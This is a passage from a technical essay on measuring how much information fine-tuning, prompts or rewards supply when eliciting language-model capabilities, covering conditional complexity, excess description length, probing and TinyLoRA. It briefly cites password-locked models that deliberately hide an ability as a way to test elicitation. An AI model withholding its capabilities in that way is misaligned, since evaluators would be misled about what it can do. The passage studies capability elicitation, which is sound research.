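Post-training raised the best scores further. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Post-training also made the programs much shorter. The pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, whereas the post-trained models' scores hardly changed with programs longer than about 10,000 bits.

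One reason may be that the models had already been trained on much of the information the programs would have supplied. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that both models' post-training data included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval. To separate this effect from a more general one, they added comparisons on translation and on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

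Because of the overlap, how much credit the model gets depends on who counts as the elicitor. If we treat the developer's post-training as part of the model, the model already had the ability and a user supplies almost nothing. But if we are asking what pre-training alone provided, the developer is also an elicitor, and the post-training examples count as information the developer supplied. We cannot tell from the short programs for the post-trained model which of those examples taught it something new.

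The experiments show that a small amount of information would have been enough to reach a certain score on a certain task. In a summary for general readers, Vergara-Browne and colleagues say their findings support the intuition that post-training "does not add much new information", which is a broader claim than the experiments justify. Olmo3's actual post-training used about 180 gigabytes of text and covered many tasks at once, and the curves put no upper limit on how much information the model absorbed from it.

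### The missing half of the subtraction

Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate only C(T, δ | θ), so they do not compute I, the quantity the proposal needs. They consider a high C plausible for GSM8K because a program would have to understand ordinary language, plan the steps and do the arithmetic.

For the shortest programs, a rough estimate of C is enough to judge the model's share of the credit, (C − b) ÷ C. With 4,358 supplied bits, that share is above 99% whenever C is more than 435,800 bits, or about 54 kilobytes. The claim that Olmo3-32B already contained nearly everything it needed to score 72.2% on GSM8K therefore assumes that no self-contained program of 54 kilobytes can do as well. Nobody has proved this, but it is much safer than assuming any particular value of C. For a score of 78.4%, the same share requires C to be more than 120 million bits, or 15 megabytes, which is harder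 to be sure of.

Their figures also imply an upper limit on C. The post-trained SmolLM3 solves 82.8% of GSM8K. Its 3 billion weights take about 48 billion bits at 16 bits each, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that an ordinary zip program shrinks the model by about a fifth. So a self-contained program of roughly 40 billion bits can reach 82.8%, and C at any lower score cannot be much larger than that.

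This produces an odd result for the pre-trained SmolLM3, whose best score of 58.4% took a program of 50 billion bits. Since b is then larger than C, the subtraction gives the model no credit. The program is almost certainly that long because it contains a complete set of fine-tuned weights, as large as the model itself, and so doesn't need the original ones. The subtraction therefore leaves out the pre-trained model's large contribution to producing those weights.

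### How loose the limits are

The figure of 50 billion is probably far above the true conditional complexity. The fine-tuned weights came from training the original model on a dataset, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues put their largest dataset, the mathematics one, at 30 million bits. If a program could repeat that training exactly, it would produce the same weights and be more than a thousand times shorter. They make a similar point about other researchers' attempts to compress fine-tuned weights to 1 bit each, which would still take 3 billion bits for SmolLM3. The finding that a pre-trained model can need gigabytes to reach its best score may therefore reflect how the program stores information more than how much the task requires.

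Stored adapters have a similar problem. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (David, Caillon and Allauzen, 2026) measures how far a trained LoRA adapter can be compressed while keeping 90% of the improvement from fine-tuning. In one experiment with Mistral-7B on GSM8K, an adapter stored at about 1 bit per number kept 86% of the gain, so most of the space in a file that allows 16 bits per number is unnecessary. The size needed also depended on the base model. Across seven models fine-tuned on the same three datasets, the dataset that needed the most bits was not always the same. A conditional measure should show this, since the amount of new information in a dataset depends on what the model has already learned.

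David and colleagues also found that a stored adapter can contain information that lowers performance on the task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions paired with the right final answers but with worked solutions from other questions. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. Heavily compressing the adapter raised accuracy to 82.9%, higher than before fine-tuning. The uncompressed adapter was larger but performed far worse, so an adapter's size can be a poor guide to how much useful information the elicitor supplied.

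Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to improve their own limits by combining two methods. They fine-tuned a model on a few batches, saved the change that each batch made to the weights, and trained a small set of multipliers that strengthened or weakened each change in each layer. The program needed to store only the batches and the multipliers. In extensive experiments, the combination did not clearly beat the existing curves. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the curves are already close to the best possible or this particular idea did not work.

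### Free libraries and the choice of machine

An uncounted library could contain a whole solution, but this is a minor concern for these experiments. The most specialised library that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used, gptzip, only does arithmetic coding with language models. The definition still allows a library that contains a solution, so parties who use the measure in a dispute, such as a developer and a regulator, would need to agree on a list of libraries.

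The constant that comes with a change of machine is a more basic difficulty, because the proof that it exists doesn't establish how large it is. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected in 1965 that reasonable machines would differ by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". Even a difference of hundreds of bits would matter here, because the GSM8K program is only 366 bits longer than the translation program. It would therefore be unwise to conclude that the mathematics needed more information than the French.

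The Python scripts show how easily such differences arise. On a machine with a built-in command for running a language model with a given prompt, most of the 3,704 bits of script would disappear, and the GSM8K program might shrink to well under 1,000 bits, even though the elicitor would have told the model just as much. With a threshold of, say, 2,000 bits, the program for the same prompt would then be over the limit on one machine and under it on the other.

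The subtraction is less sensitive, because if C is millions of bits or more, a difference of a few thousand bits hardly changes the model's share of the credit. For comparing short prompts with each other, it makes more sense to leave out the script and count only the compressed text.

### The cost of finding the program

The count covers only the finished program, not the work of finding it. For each method, Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many settings and kept the programs that performed best for their length. An adapter may also have been trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, none of which are counted.

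This is the right rule for attributing the ability, because the search can affect the answers only through the program. A 4,358-bit program can carry at most 4,358 bits of information from the examples, however many the elicitor consulted. Any other information in the answers must come from the model, the libraries or the test question.

Picking the best of many programs can slightly inflate the reported score if the same test questions are used to pick the program and to score it. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score of 72.2% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. The best of 100 equally good programs might therefore look about 3 points better than it is. That is much smaller than a rise from below 30% to above 70%, but it could explain part of the difference between neighbouring points on a curve.

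The uncounted search matters more when the question is who could obtain the performance. A person who does not have the program may need a large dataset, expert knowledge and a lot of computing to find it. Once somebody has found it, anyone can copy it, and at 545 bytes it fits in a short message. A low conditional complexity means that such a short program exists, whether or not it is easy to find.

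### Judging releases of model weights

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest a safety use for I, in which a low value means that releasing a model's weights does not make a dangerous task easier. This reading is correct because I is the number of bits that the weights save. A low C(T, δ | θ) means nearly the opposite, because a short program is then enough to get the dangerous performance from the model. That is alarming unless the task was already simple without the model. The experiments estimate only this conditional complexity, so it would be easy to apply the rule for I to it by mistake.

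Another problem with the suggestion is that the method gives only upper limits on the length of the shortest program. If testers get a dangerous performance out of a model with a 5,000-bit program, they know that 5,000 bits are enough. But they can't conclude that a model is safe because their best program takes 5 billion bits, since someone else may find a shorter one. The measurements can therefore give a reason to withhold the weights, but failing to find a short program is only weak evidence for releasing them.

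The asymmetry matters because a release is permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that people can modify open-weight models arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. If a developer searches for short programs, finds none and publishes the weights, it cannot take the weights back when a user finds such a program a month later.

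## Measuring the information a model absorbs from fine-tuning data

A program built from training examples must store every detail of them, including names and phrases from which the model learns nothing. In January 2026, Donoway and colleagues proposed a measure called excess description length (EDL), which counts only the information that makes a model better at predicting new answers. The idea came from the dispute about probes, the small classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activity.

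### Did the probe read the answer or learn it?

A typical probe predicts a property of a word, such as whether it is a noun, from the list of numbers a network uses to represent the word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) pointed out that if the representation preserves all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from enough labels. High accuracy may then reveal little about the network.

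Hewitt and Liang's remedy was a control task, which uses the same words and the same 45 part-of-speech tags but assigns each distinct word a random tag. "Dog", for example, might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. They reasoned that the network cannot have encoded these arbitrary pairings, so the probe has to memorise them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a simple linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer did about as well on the real tags, at 97.3%, but also got 92.8% of the random ones right. Its accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes, because it could learn random tags almost as accurately.

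Control tasks are still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares 50 probes of two newer language models with probes trained on shuffled labels, and the real probes did better in every case. But a high score on a control task can't be attributed to the probe alone, because the pre-trained model may itself make random labels easier to learn. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a language model that did the tagging through a prompt got 74.48% of the random tags right.

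Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the choice between a probe reading information from a representation and learning the task itself as a "false dichotomy". The best-performing probe, however complex, gives the best estimate of how much information the representation holds about parts of speech. But the network computes its representation from the sentence, so the representation cannot hold more of this information than the sentence does, and by this measure the network adds none. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers need to define how easy the information is to extract.

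Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured the bits needed to send a dataset's tags to someone who already has the model's representations. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the tags with a code that treats all tags as equally likely. Both parties then train a probe on those tags and use it to encode the next block. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far before each new block, and the blocks get larger. If the pattern is easy to find, the probe learns it from the first blocks and the remaining tags take few bits.

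This distinguished the two tasks, which accuracy had not done. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe scored higher on the random tags than on the real ones, 96.3% against 93.7%, but sending the random tags took 302,000 bits and the real ones 173,000. One layer up, the random tags took 515,000 bits and the real ones 96,000. Voita and Titov also subtracted the bits that the fully trained probe would need for the same tags, and interpreted the remainder as the bits needed to describe the probe itself. Donoway and colleagues call this split a precursor of EDL.

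### Sending a fine-tuned model as a list of answers

In EDL, the model being fine-tuned takes the place of the probe. Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have it too. Both have the original model and have agreed on every detail of the training, down to the random seeds. Bob also has the training questions, but only Alice has the answers.

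Alice can give Bob the fine-tuned model without sending the new weights, which might take billions of bits. She encodes the first answer with the original model's probabilities, and Bob decodes it with his own copy. Both then train their copies on the first question and answer, so the copies change in the same way, and Alice uses the updated model to encode the second answer. When Bob has all the answers, he also has Alice's model. Any further passes over the data add no bits to the message, because Bob can repeat them on his own.

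The total number of bits Alice sends is the prequential code length. For n questions x with answers y,

prequential code length = Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θᵢ₋₁),

where θᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights after training on the first i − 1 answers, and the sum runs from i = 1 to n. "Prequential" is short for "predictive sequential". The sum is simply the loss that training software records during the first pass through the data, so it takes no extra computing.

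Some of those bits never become useful to the model. If half the answers in a dataset come from coin tosses, Alice has to send them, but they do not help Bob predict anything new. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what the finished model would still need for the same number of fresh answers:

EDL = prequential code length − n × (finished model's average loss, in bits, on new questions).

On a graph of loss against training examples, EDL is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final test loss.

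Two related measures differ from EDL in the loss they subtract. Surplus description length, which Whitney and colleagues introduced in 2021, subtracts the lowest loss that any setting of the weights could achieve, so it is never smaller than EDL. That loss is often unknown, which makes the measure impossible to calculate. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) uses the regret, which subtracts the finished model's loss on the training answers themselves. This loss is almost zero if the model has memorised those answers, so regret includes the memorised information, while EDL leaves out anything that does not help with new questions.

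### Two models that finish with the same score

Suppose Alice fine-tunes two models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Both models start at chance, so encoding each answer takes 2 bits. By the end of fine-tuning, it takes 0.2 bits with either model, which corresponds to a probability of about 87% on the correct option.

The first model drops to 0.2 bits per answer after training on one example. Alice sends 2 bits for the first answer and 0.2 for each of the other 999, or 201.8 in all. Encoding 1,000 new answers with the finished model would take 200 bits, so the EDL is 1.8 bits.

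The second model improves by the same small amount with every example. Its answers take 1.1 bits on average, so Alice sends about 1,100 bits, and the EDL is about 900.

The two models scored the same before and after fine-tuning, yet the second absorbed 500 times as much information from its training data. A natural explanation is that the first model could already answer the questions and only had to learn what the tester wanted, while the second had to learn the subject.

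The two models differ less in surplus description length. If the lowest achievable loss were 0.1 bits, the surplus would be about 102 bits for the first model and 1,000 for the second. Nearly all of the first model's 102 bits come from its loss remaining 0.1 bits above that minimum, a gap that is counted 1,000 times.

Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL changes with the size of the training set, which requires a separate training run for each size. If we extend the example on the assumption that both models stop improving at 0.2 bits, the EDL per training example is as follows:

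| Training examples | Model that learns at once | Model that learns gradually |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 bits | 0.002 bits |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.0018 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.00018 | 0.09 |

In the first column of results, each additional example gives the model less information than the one before. In the second column, the information gained per example rises until the model has mastered the task, then falls. Donoway and colleagues regard a steady fall as the sign that fine-tuning is unlocking a capability the model already has, and an initial rise as the sign that it is teaching a new one.

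### What the figure depends on

Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is at least zero in expectation, but only if training is "population-monotonic", meaning that no training step, on average, raises the model's loss over the whole range of questions. Small steps usually satisfy this condition. Training for too long on too little data can violate it, because the model begins to memorise the training data and gets worse at other questions. If the second model in the example had overfitted in later passes and ended at 2.5 bits per new answer, its EDL would be 1,100 − 2,500 = −1,400 bits. A negative EDL is a sign that training has damaged the model's predictions.

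The same condition also limits expected EDL to a range. The first term of the sum is the whole improvement per question, 1.8 bits in the example, and none of the other terms is negative on average, so expected EDL is at least 1.8 bits. It is at most 1,800 bits, the improvement multiplied by the number of examples. The model that learned at once is at the bottom of this range, and the one that learned gradually is halfway up.

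EDL also depends on the training algorithm. Suppose one learning rate lowers a model's loss from 2 bits to 0.2 bits per example over the first 50 examples, and a lower rate takes 200 examples. The EDL is about 45 bits in the first case and 180 in the second, although the model and the data are the same. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence desirable because some procedures extract information more efficiently than others, and they advise keeping the algorithm fixed when comparing models. But the same learning rate may suit one model and not another, so fixing the algorithm does not make the comparison entirely fair.

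Batch size can matter even more. Training software usually updates the weights only after each batch of examples, so every answer in the first batch has to be encoded with the untrained model. With batches of 32, the model that learns at once would take 2 bits for each of the first 32 answers, and its EDL would rise from 1.8 to 57.6 bits. The choice of settings also carries information. If Alice tried 1,000 combinations and kept the best one, telling Bob which it was would take about 10 bits, over five times the 1.8-bit EDL.

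Another reason small values are hard to measure is that the sum of many losses varies from run to run. Donoway and colleagues show that its standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of examples. If the loss on single answers has a standard deviation of 0.8 bits, the total for 1,000 answers has one of about 25 bits. A researcher could easily detect an EDL of 900 bits in such a run but could not tell 1.8 bits from zero. Supporting a claim about a few bits requires very small training sets and many repeated runs.

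Finally, EDL may overstate the information in the finished model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) compares prequential estimates with estimates from a different code, in which a series of teacher models stay close to the model in training and guide it toward the target. The prequential estimates were typically several times larger. So even if the EDL is 900 bits, there may be a much shorter description of what the model learned.

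### Random answers, rare skills and many concepts

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified cases to show what EDL does and does not measure. In the simplest, the answers are random. For 1,000 four-option questions, Alice must send 2,000 bits, and the finished model still needs 2 bits for each new answer, so the EDL is zero. It stays near zero however much compute is used in training, provided that the model does not become overconfident. A model that memorised the random answers and then guessed overconfidently on new questions could need 3 bits for each, which would make the EDL −1,000 bits. The regret of a model that memorised all the answers would be 2,000 bits.

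A skill that is rarely needed may also add little to the EDL. If a model learns a rule that saves 2 bits per answer but applies to only 1% of questions, it saves an average of 0.02 bits per question. Over 1,000 training examples, the rule can add at most 20 bits to the EDL. A developer who measures EDL on a broad mixture of questions could therefore miss a dangerous skill that the model learned from a small part of the data, so the test needs to focus on that skill.

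The case closest to ordinary teaching is a subject made up of many separate concepts. Suppose there are 100, each training example covers one of them at random, and the model saves 2 bits on every question about a concept it has seen. With K concepts, a saving of Δ bits and n examples, Donoway and colleagues derive

expected EDL ≈ KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)].

After 10 examples, the EDL is about 0.9 bits, or 0.09 bits per example. The model has learned several concepts, but most test questions are about other concepts. After 179 examples, the EDL is 107 bits, and the per-example figure peaks at 0.6 bits. After 1,000 examples, the EDL has levelled off at 200 bits, and the per-example figure has fallen to 0.2 bits.

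By Donoway and colleagues' own formula, the change comes earlier than they describe. They place it near the point at which the model has seen every concept, but at the peak the model has seen about 83 of the 100 concepts, and seeing all 100 takes 519 examples on average. A researcher who expected the peak only at full coverage might keep looking for too long or misjudge how many concepts the task involves.

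### Format that hides content

A model may assign a low probability to an answer it has already learned because the wording differs from its usual phrasing. Suppose the training answers all begin "The answer is". If encoding those words takes 10 bits at first, and this falls steadily to about zero over 20 examples, learning the format adds about 100 bits to the EDL. For the model that needed only 1.8 bits to identify what the tester wanted, over 98% of the new total would come from the wording.

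Format can also make teaching look like unlocking. If the gradual learner also has to learn this format, its EDL per example falls from about 5 bits after 20 examples to 0.6 after about 330. A researcher who stopped at 300 would miss the later rise to 1.0 at 1,000 examples, which occurs as the content begins to dominate.

Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or teaching the format beforehand through instructions or examples. This works well when the answer is a multiple-choice letter or a final number. It is harder to apply to an essay or a computer program, where nobody can cleanly separate form from substance.

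### How much can one label tell?

Donoway and colleagues use another simplified case to explain how a single example can unlock an ability. A model assigns equal probability to m rules that the task might follow, and one labelled example is consistent with only one of them. The example reduces the model's uncertainty from log₂ m bits to zero, so they say that even a yes-or-no label can provide log₂ m bits of information about the rule.

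As a statement about averages, this is wrong. The information that a label Y gives about a rule h is

I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h),

which cannot be larger than H(Y), the label's own entropy. A yes-or-no label has an entropy of at most 1 bit. With 1,024 equally likely rules, it takes at least 10 such labels on average to identify the right one.

A single label can carry more than 1 bit if it is surprising. Suppose seven of eight equally likely rules predict "yes" for a question and one predicts "no". A "no" answer has probability 1/8, so it carries 3 bits and identifies the correct rule. A "yes" answer carries only 0.19 bits and leaves seven rules possible. The average is 0.54 bits. People are likely to remember and publish the surprising case, which makes it look more typical than it is.

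The paper is inconsistent on this point. In their discussion of common confusions, Donoway and colleagues say that the mutual information between label and rule can reach log₂ m even when the label's entropy is small. That is false for averages. In the formal statement of the toy model, they say that one example can add at most the smaller of log₂ k and log₂ m bits to EDL, where k is the number of possible labels. This limit holds for averages if the model's initial probabilities are well calibrated, but a single example can exceed it. The surprising "no" carries 3 bits, although log₂ k is only 1 when there are two possible labels.

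The formal statement also assumes that exactly one rule fits the example and that the rules are spread evenly over the possible labels. These conditions can hold together only if there are as many labels as rules, and then log₂ k and log₂ m are equal. So the proposition does not cover the case it was meant to explain, in which a label with few possible values picks out one of many rules.

The explanation of unlocking holds without the stronger claim. If a model is choosing between two rules that disagree on every question, one yes-or-no label provides the 1 bit needed to pick the right rule, and the model then saves 1 bit on every question it answers. Language models also rarely learn from two-valued labels. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", to which someone might want the reply "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One reply is enough to show which kind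 the elicitor wants, because the model can already produce every kind and only needs to learn which one to give.

### Unlocking and teaching in experiments

*Bits That Count* reports experiments with EDL on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It concludes that unlocking a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to reach comparable performance. According to Donoway and colleagues' preview of their results, the models included Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, which was presumably trained on the collection of simple children's stories of that name.

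As the training set grew, EDL per token fell steadily when the models already had the ability but rose at first when they lacked it. In a control test, shuffling the answers so that they no longer matched the questions reduced the EDL almost to zero.

An argument from this pattern alone could be circular. To show that EDL separates models that have an ability from models that lack it, researchers must first decide which models have it, and for most tasks the only evidence is the kind of score that made the question hard. A falling curve could simply mean that the task was easy.

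In the most persuasive result, the researchers avoided this problem by changing the model's knowledge themselves, so they knew what had changed. They first taught a model a prerequisite skill, such as multiplication through operator notation, and then measured the EDL on the target task. The task went from showing the pattern of teaching to showing the pattern of unlocking, and the amount of information needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This shows that relevant prior knowledge can greatly reduce EDL, as expected, but not that it is the only thing that can produce a small EDL.

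Teaching the prerequisite first did not reduce the total information the model needed, because the bits saved on the target task had to reach it earlier, while it was learning the prerequisite. If one company teaches the prerequisite and another fine-tunes on the target, the second company's EDL will be small, and the model will seem to have needed hardly any help.

The measurement can also be tested on models whose developers deliberately hid an ability, such as those in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, because these models certainly have the ability.

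Donoway and colleagues also looked for the point at which LoRA, a parameter-efficient fine-tuning method, began to do worse than training the whole model. They measured this point as the EDL divided by the number of trained parameters. It was roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for unlocking and above 1 bit for teaching. With a million trained parameters, that would be an EDL of 10,000 to 100,000 bits for unlocking and over a million bits for teaching.

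These thresholds cannot simply be the amount of information a parameter can hold, because that amount would not be 1 bit in one experiment and 0.01 in another. In *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured storage directly and found that LoRA adapters hold a couple of bits per trained parameter. That capacity is compatible with the threshold for teaching an ability but is at least 20 times the threshold for unlocking one, so something other than a lack of space must limit an adapter that is unlocking an ability. Donoway and colleagues say that the theoretical basis of the thresholds and their exact values are open questions.

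Classifying an unfamiliar model by its bits per parameter alone seems unwise until someone explains the lower threshold. The largest model in the preview had 14 billion parameters, and the figures may differ for much larger models. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap.

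### What the count leaves out

Bob is given the questions, so EDL does not count any information in them. This omission can be large. If a question has 200 characters and English carries about 1 bit per character, 1,000 questions contain 200,000 bits, whereas Alice sent 202 bits for the answers when the model learned at once. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the questions too, so their figures are not comparable with EDL.

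Most of the information in the questions may be irrelevant, but some of it can be what the model needs. For example, an elicitor could pair the same list of 1,000 yes-or-no answers with suitable film reviews to teach a model to recognise favourable ones, or with suitable numbers to teach it to recognise primes. The two datasets differ only in their questions, so the model can learn which task to do only from them. A model with a latent ability may lack only that information.

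An elicitor can also convey a rule through the choice of questions. If the elicitor always starts with a question for which only the correct rule gives the answer "no", a model that recognized this pattern could infer the rule before seeing the answer. The elicitor might even write the method into the questions as hints or explanations. These would make the answers easier to predict, so EDL would fall, and the elicitor would seem to have supplied less information when they had supplied more.

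It is reasonable to count only the answers when they are scarce and everyone already has the questions. For example, anyone can write arithmetic problems, and a would-be attacker may know which questions to ask about a pathogen but have nobody to answer them.

A more basic problem for the proposal is that EDL measures the information the model absorbed, while the argument for crediting the model depends on the information the elicitor supplied. Donoway and colleagues make this distinction, and treat the prequential code length as the information supplied. The model that learned at once was given 201.8 bits of answers and absorbed 1.8 bits. The model that learned gradually was given about 1,100 bits and absorbed about 900.

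Using EDL as the supplied bits, b, can give absurd results. For example, an elicitor could fine-tune a base model on the list of 10,000 names with random four-digit numbers, which the model has never seen, until it can recite every number. If the test for EDL uses new names, training on the list doesn't help, so the EDL is about zero. Subtracting zero from the 132,877 bits in the list would give the base model full credit for numbers it learned from the elicitor. The prequential code length avoids this mistake because it counts all 132,877 bits that Alice had to send.

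A tester applying the subtraction to fine-tuning should therefore use the prequential code length for b and treat the training questions the same way on both sides. Either b includes the questions, or the unaided program that defines the task complexity may also read them, and they don't count toward its length. EDL is still useful for estimating how much of the data made a difference. In the example where the model learned at once, it shows that the other 999 answers were unnecessary and that the elicitor could have reached the same result by sending only 2 bits.

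EDL also doesn't measure how a model improved its predictions. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model can learn a statistical shortcut and have the same EDL as one that learns a sound method, as long as both predict the test answers equally well. Their analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the elicitor sends back only scores, so there are no labels for Alice to encode.

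## Counting trained parameters and the information in rewards

Reinforcement learning gives Alice no answers to encode, but she can still measure the change to the model. If an update fits in n bits, she could have sent at most 2ⁿ different updates, so Bob learns at most n bits from it. The supplied bits, b, are therefore at most n plus the length of the code that applies the update. This limit holds for any kind of training. It uses only the size of the update, whereas Donoway and colleagues estimate how many bits of data each trained parameter absorbs.

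For ordinary fine-tuning, the limit is far too high to be useful. If a model has 7.6 billion weights stored at 16 bits each, the update takes 122 billion bits. Delta compression can lower the limit by subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and storing the differences coarsely. At 1 bit per weight, the update takes 7.6 billion bits. The lower limit applies only to the model that Bob rebuilds from the compressed update, so the tester has to score that model too.

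The other way is to train very few parameters. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap to full fine-tuning, and closing 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap closed across several model families, sizes and kinds of task. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits and 10,000 hold 160,000, so the second half of the improvement needs far more capacity than the first.

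Because the choice was random, Bob can regenerate it from a short seed, so Alice needs to send only the new values. If she had searched a 7-billion-weight model for the best 100 parameters, telling Bob which ones she picked would take about 2,700 bits, more than the values themselves.

### TinyLoRA and its thirteen numbers

LoRA cannot get down to a handful of parameters, because its two thin matrices are as long as the weight matrix they correct. On Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, even rank 1 means training about 3 million numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, get below this with a method called TinyLoRA, which reuses what is already in the frozen weights:

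1. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, splits each weight matrix W into directions ranked by how strongly W acts along them. TinyLoRA keeps the top r directions, usually two. In the formula below, U, Σ and V hold these directions and their strengths.
2. The correction only recombines those directions, so an r-by-r matrix R is enough to describe it: W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, stops here and trains R.
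3. TinyLoRA builds R from fixed random matrices, R = v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ, and trains only the multipliers v₁ to vᵤ.
4. Many matrices in the network share the same multipliers. A model with 80 layers and seven matrices in each would otherwise need at least 560 trained numbers. With sharing, it could have just one.

Bob can compute the directions from his own copy of the model and generate the random matrices from a seed. The update has thirteen multipliers at 16 bits each, for a total of 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

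Reinforcement learning with this update brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K's school word problems, and training 120 parameters brought it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with updates of the same sizes reached only 83% and 84%. Training a single parameter improved the score by about 4 points, even though the elicitor only picked one of the 65,536 possible values of a 16-bit number.

The gain on GSM8K from training 13 parameters is unclear because the paper gives inconsistent starting scores. The text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, but a results table lists it as 88.2% and lists 76.0% for the smaller 3-billion-weight version. The gain is 15 points from a start of 76% and about 3 from 88.2%. If 88.2% is right, supervised fine-tuning with 13 parameters lowered the model's score.

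The results on harder tests are more convincing. These runs used competition mathematics problems for training:

| Trained parameters | Size of update | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 88.2% | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 208 bits | 91.8% | 74.6% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 3,136 bits | 92.2% | 76.6% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 122 billion bits | 91.7% | 78.2% | 55.2% |

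Training only thirteen parameters gave about two thirds of the average improvement from training all the model's parameters. The first and last rows come from an earlier study, so differences in testing may account for part of the gap between the rows. The model's developer had already post-trained it, and the 208 bits don't measure how much it learned then.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. This fits their findings that larger models needed smaller updates and that Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pre-training. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports a similar effect of size. Fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model,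 greatly improved a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, but versions with 1.5 and 7 billion gained little or got worse. All three were trained on the same solutions, so the difference must come from the models.

### Why the same 208 bits did more with rewards

A 13-parameter update holds 208 bits however the elicitor trains it, so the advantage of reinforcement learning must come from what those bits encode. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model to make every word of the given solutions more likely. At about 1 bit per word fragment, 7,500 solutions of 150 fragments each contain over a million bits, most of them about phrasing. Morris and colleagues think that a tiny update trained this way fills its capacity with such details. In reinforcement learning, features of an attempt that are unrelated to its correctness tend to cancel out over many attempts.

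They acknowledge a weakness in the comparison, which is that the solutions used in supervised fine-tuning came from elsewhere, while in reinforcement learning the model practised on its own attempts. Li and Liu argue that the comparison should use supervised fine-tuning on solutions that the model wrote itself and a checker approved. If this worked as well as reinforcement learning with 13 parameters, the advantage would come from the source of the solutions rather than from the rewards.

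### Which number did the elicitor supply?

In the GSM8K runs, the model attempted each of 7,500 problems four times per pass and made three passes through the set. Training therefore used up to 90,000 right-or-wrong scores, more than 400 times the number of bits in the finished update.

The smaller number is the right one to use when attributing the ability. The 90,000 scores can affect the model's answers to new questions only through the update, so they are part of the work of finding the update, like the search for a short program.

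Trying 64 ways of sharing the multipliers and keeping the best would add 6 bits to the 208. The true figure could also be lower than 208, since a trained network seldom uses all the precision available to it.

### At most one bit per score

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article by John Schulman of that AI company, explains how little a score can convey. After each attempt, the training software works out which change to the weights would make that attempt more likely. This direction depends on the model and the attempt, but not on whether the attempt was right. The score only determines whether to move along the direction or against it, and how far. If G is the resulting update, R the rule that decides which answers earn a reward and A the attempt's score relative to the others, then

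I(G; R | training so far) ≤ H(A).

A score with two possible values has an entropy of at most 1 bit, which it reaches only when right and wrong are equally likely. If the model is right 76% of the time, a score carries 0.80 bits on average, and at 91% it carries 0.44. A score carries no information on a problem that the model always or never solves. The limit applies to this family of training methods. Thinking Machines points out that a model also trained to predict its surroundings might learn much more from each attempt.

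The article uses the limit to explain why rank-1 LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. One run had about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the scores could supply at most 320,000 bits, while the adapter had 3 million parameters. TinyLoRA did well with far less capacity than the number of scores would suggest it needed, so that number is only an upper bound.

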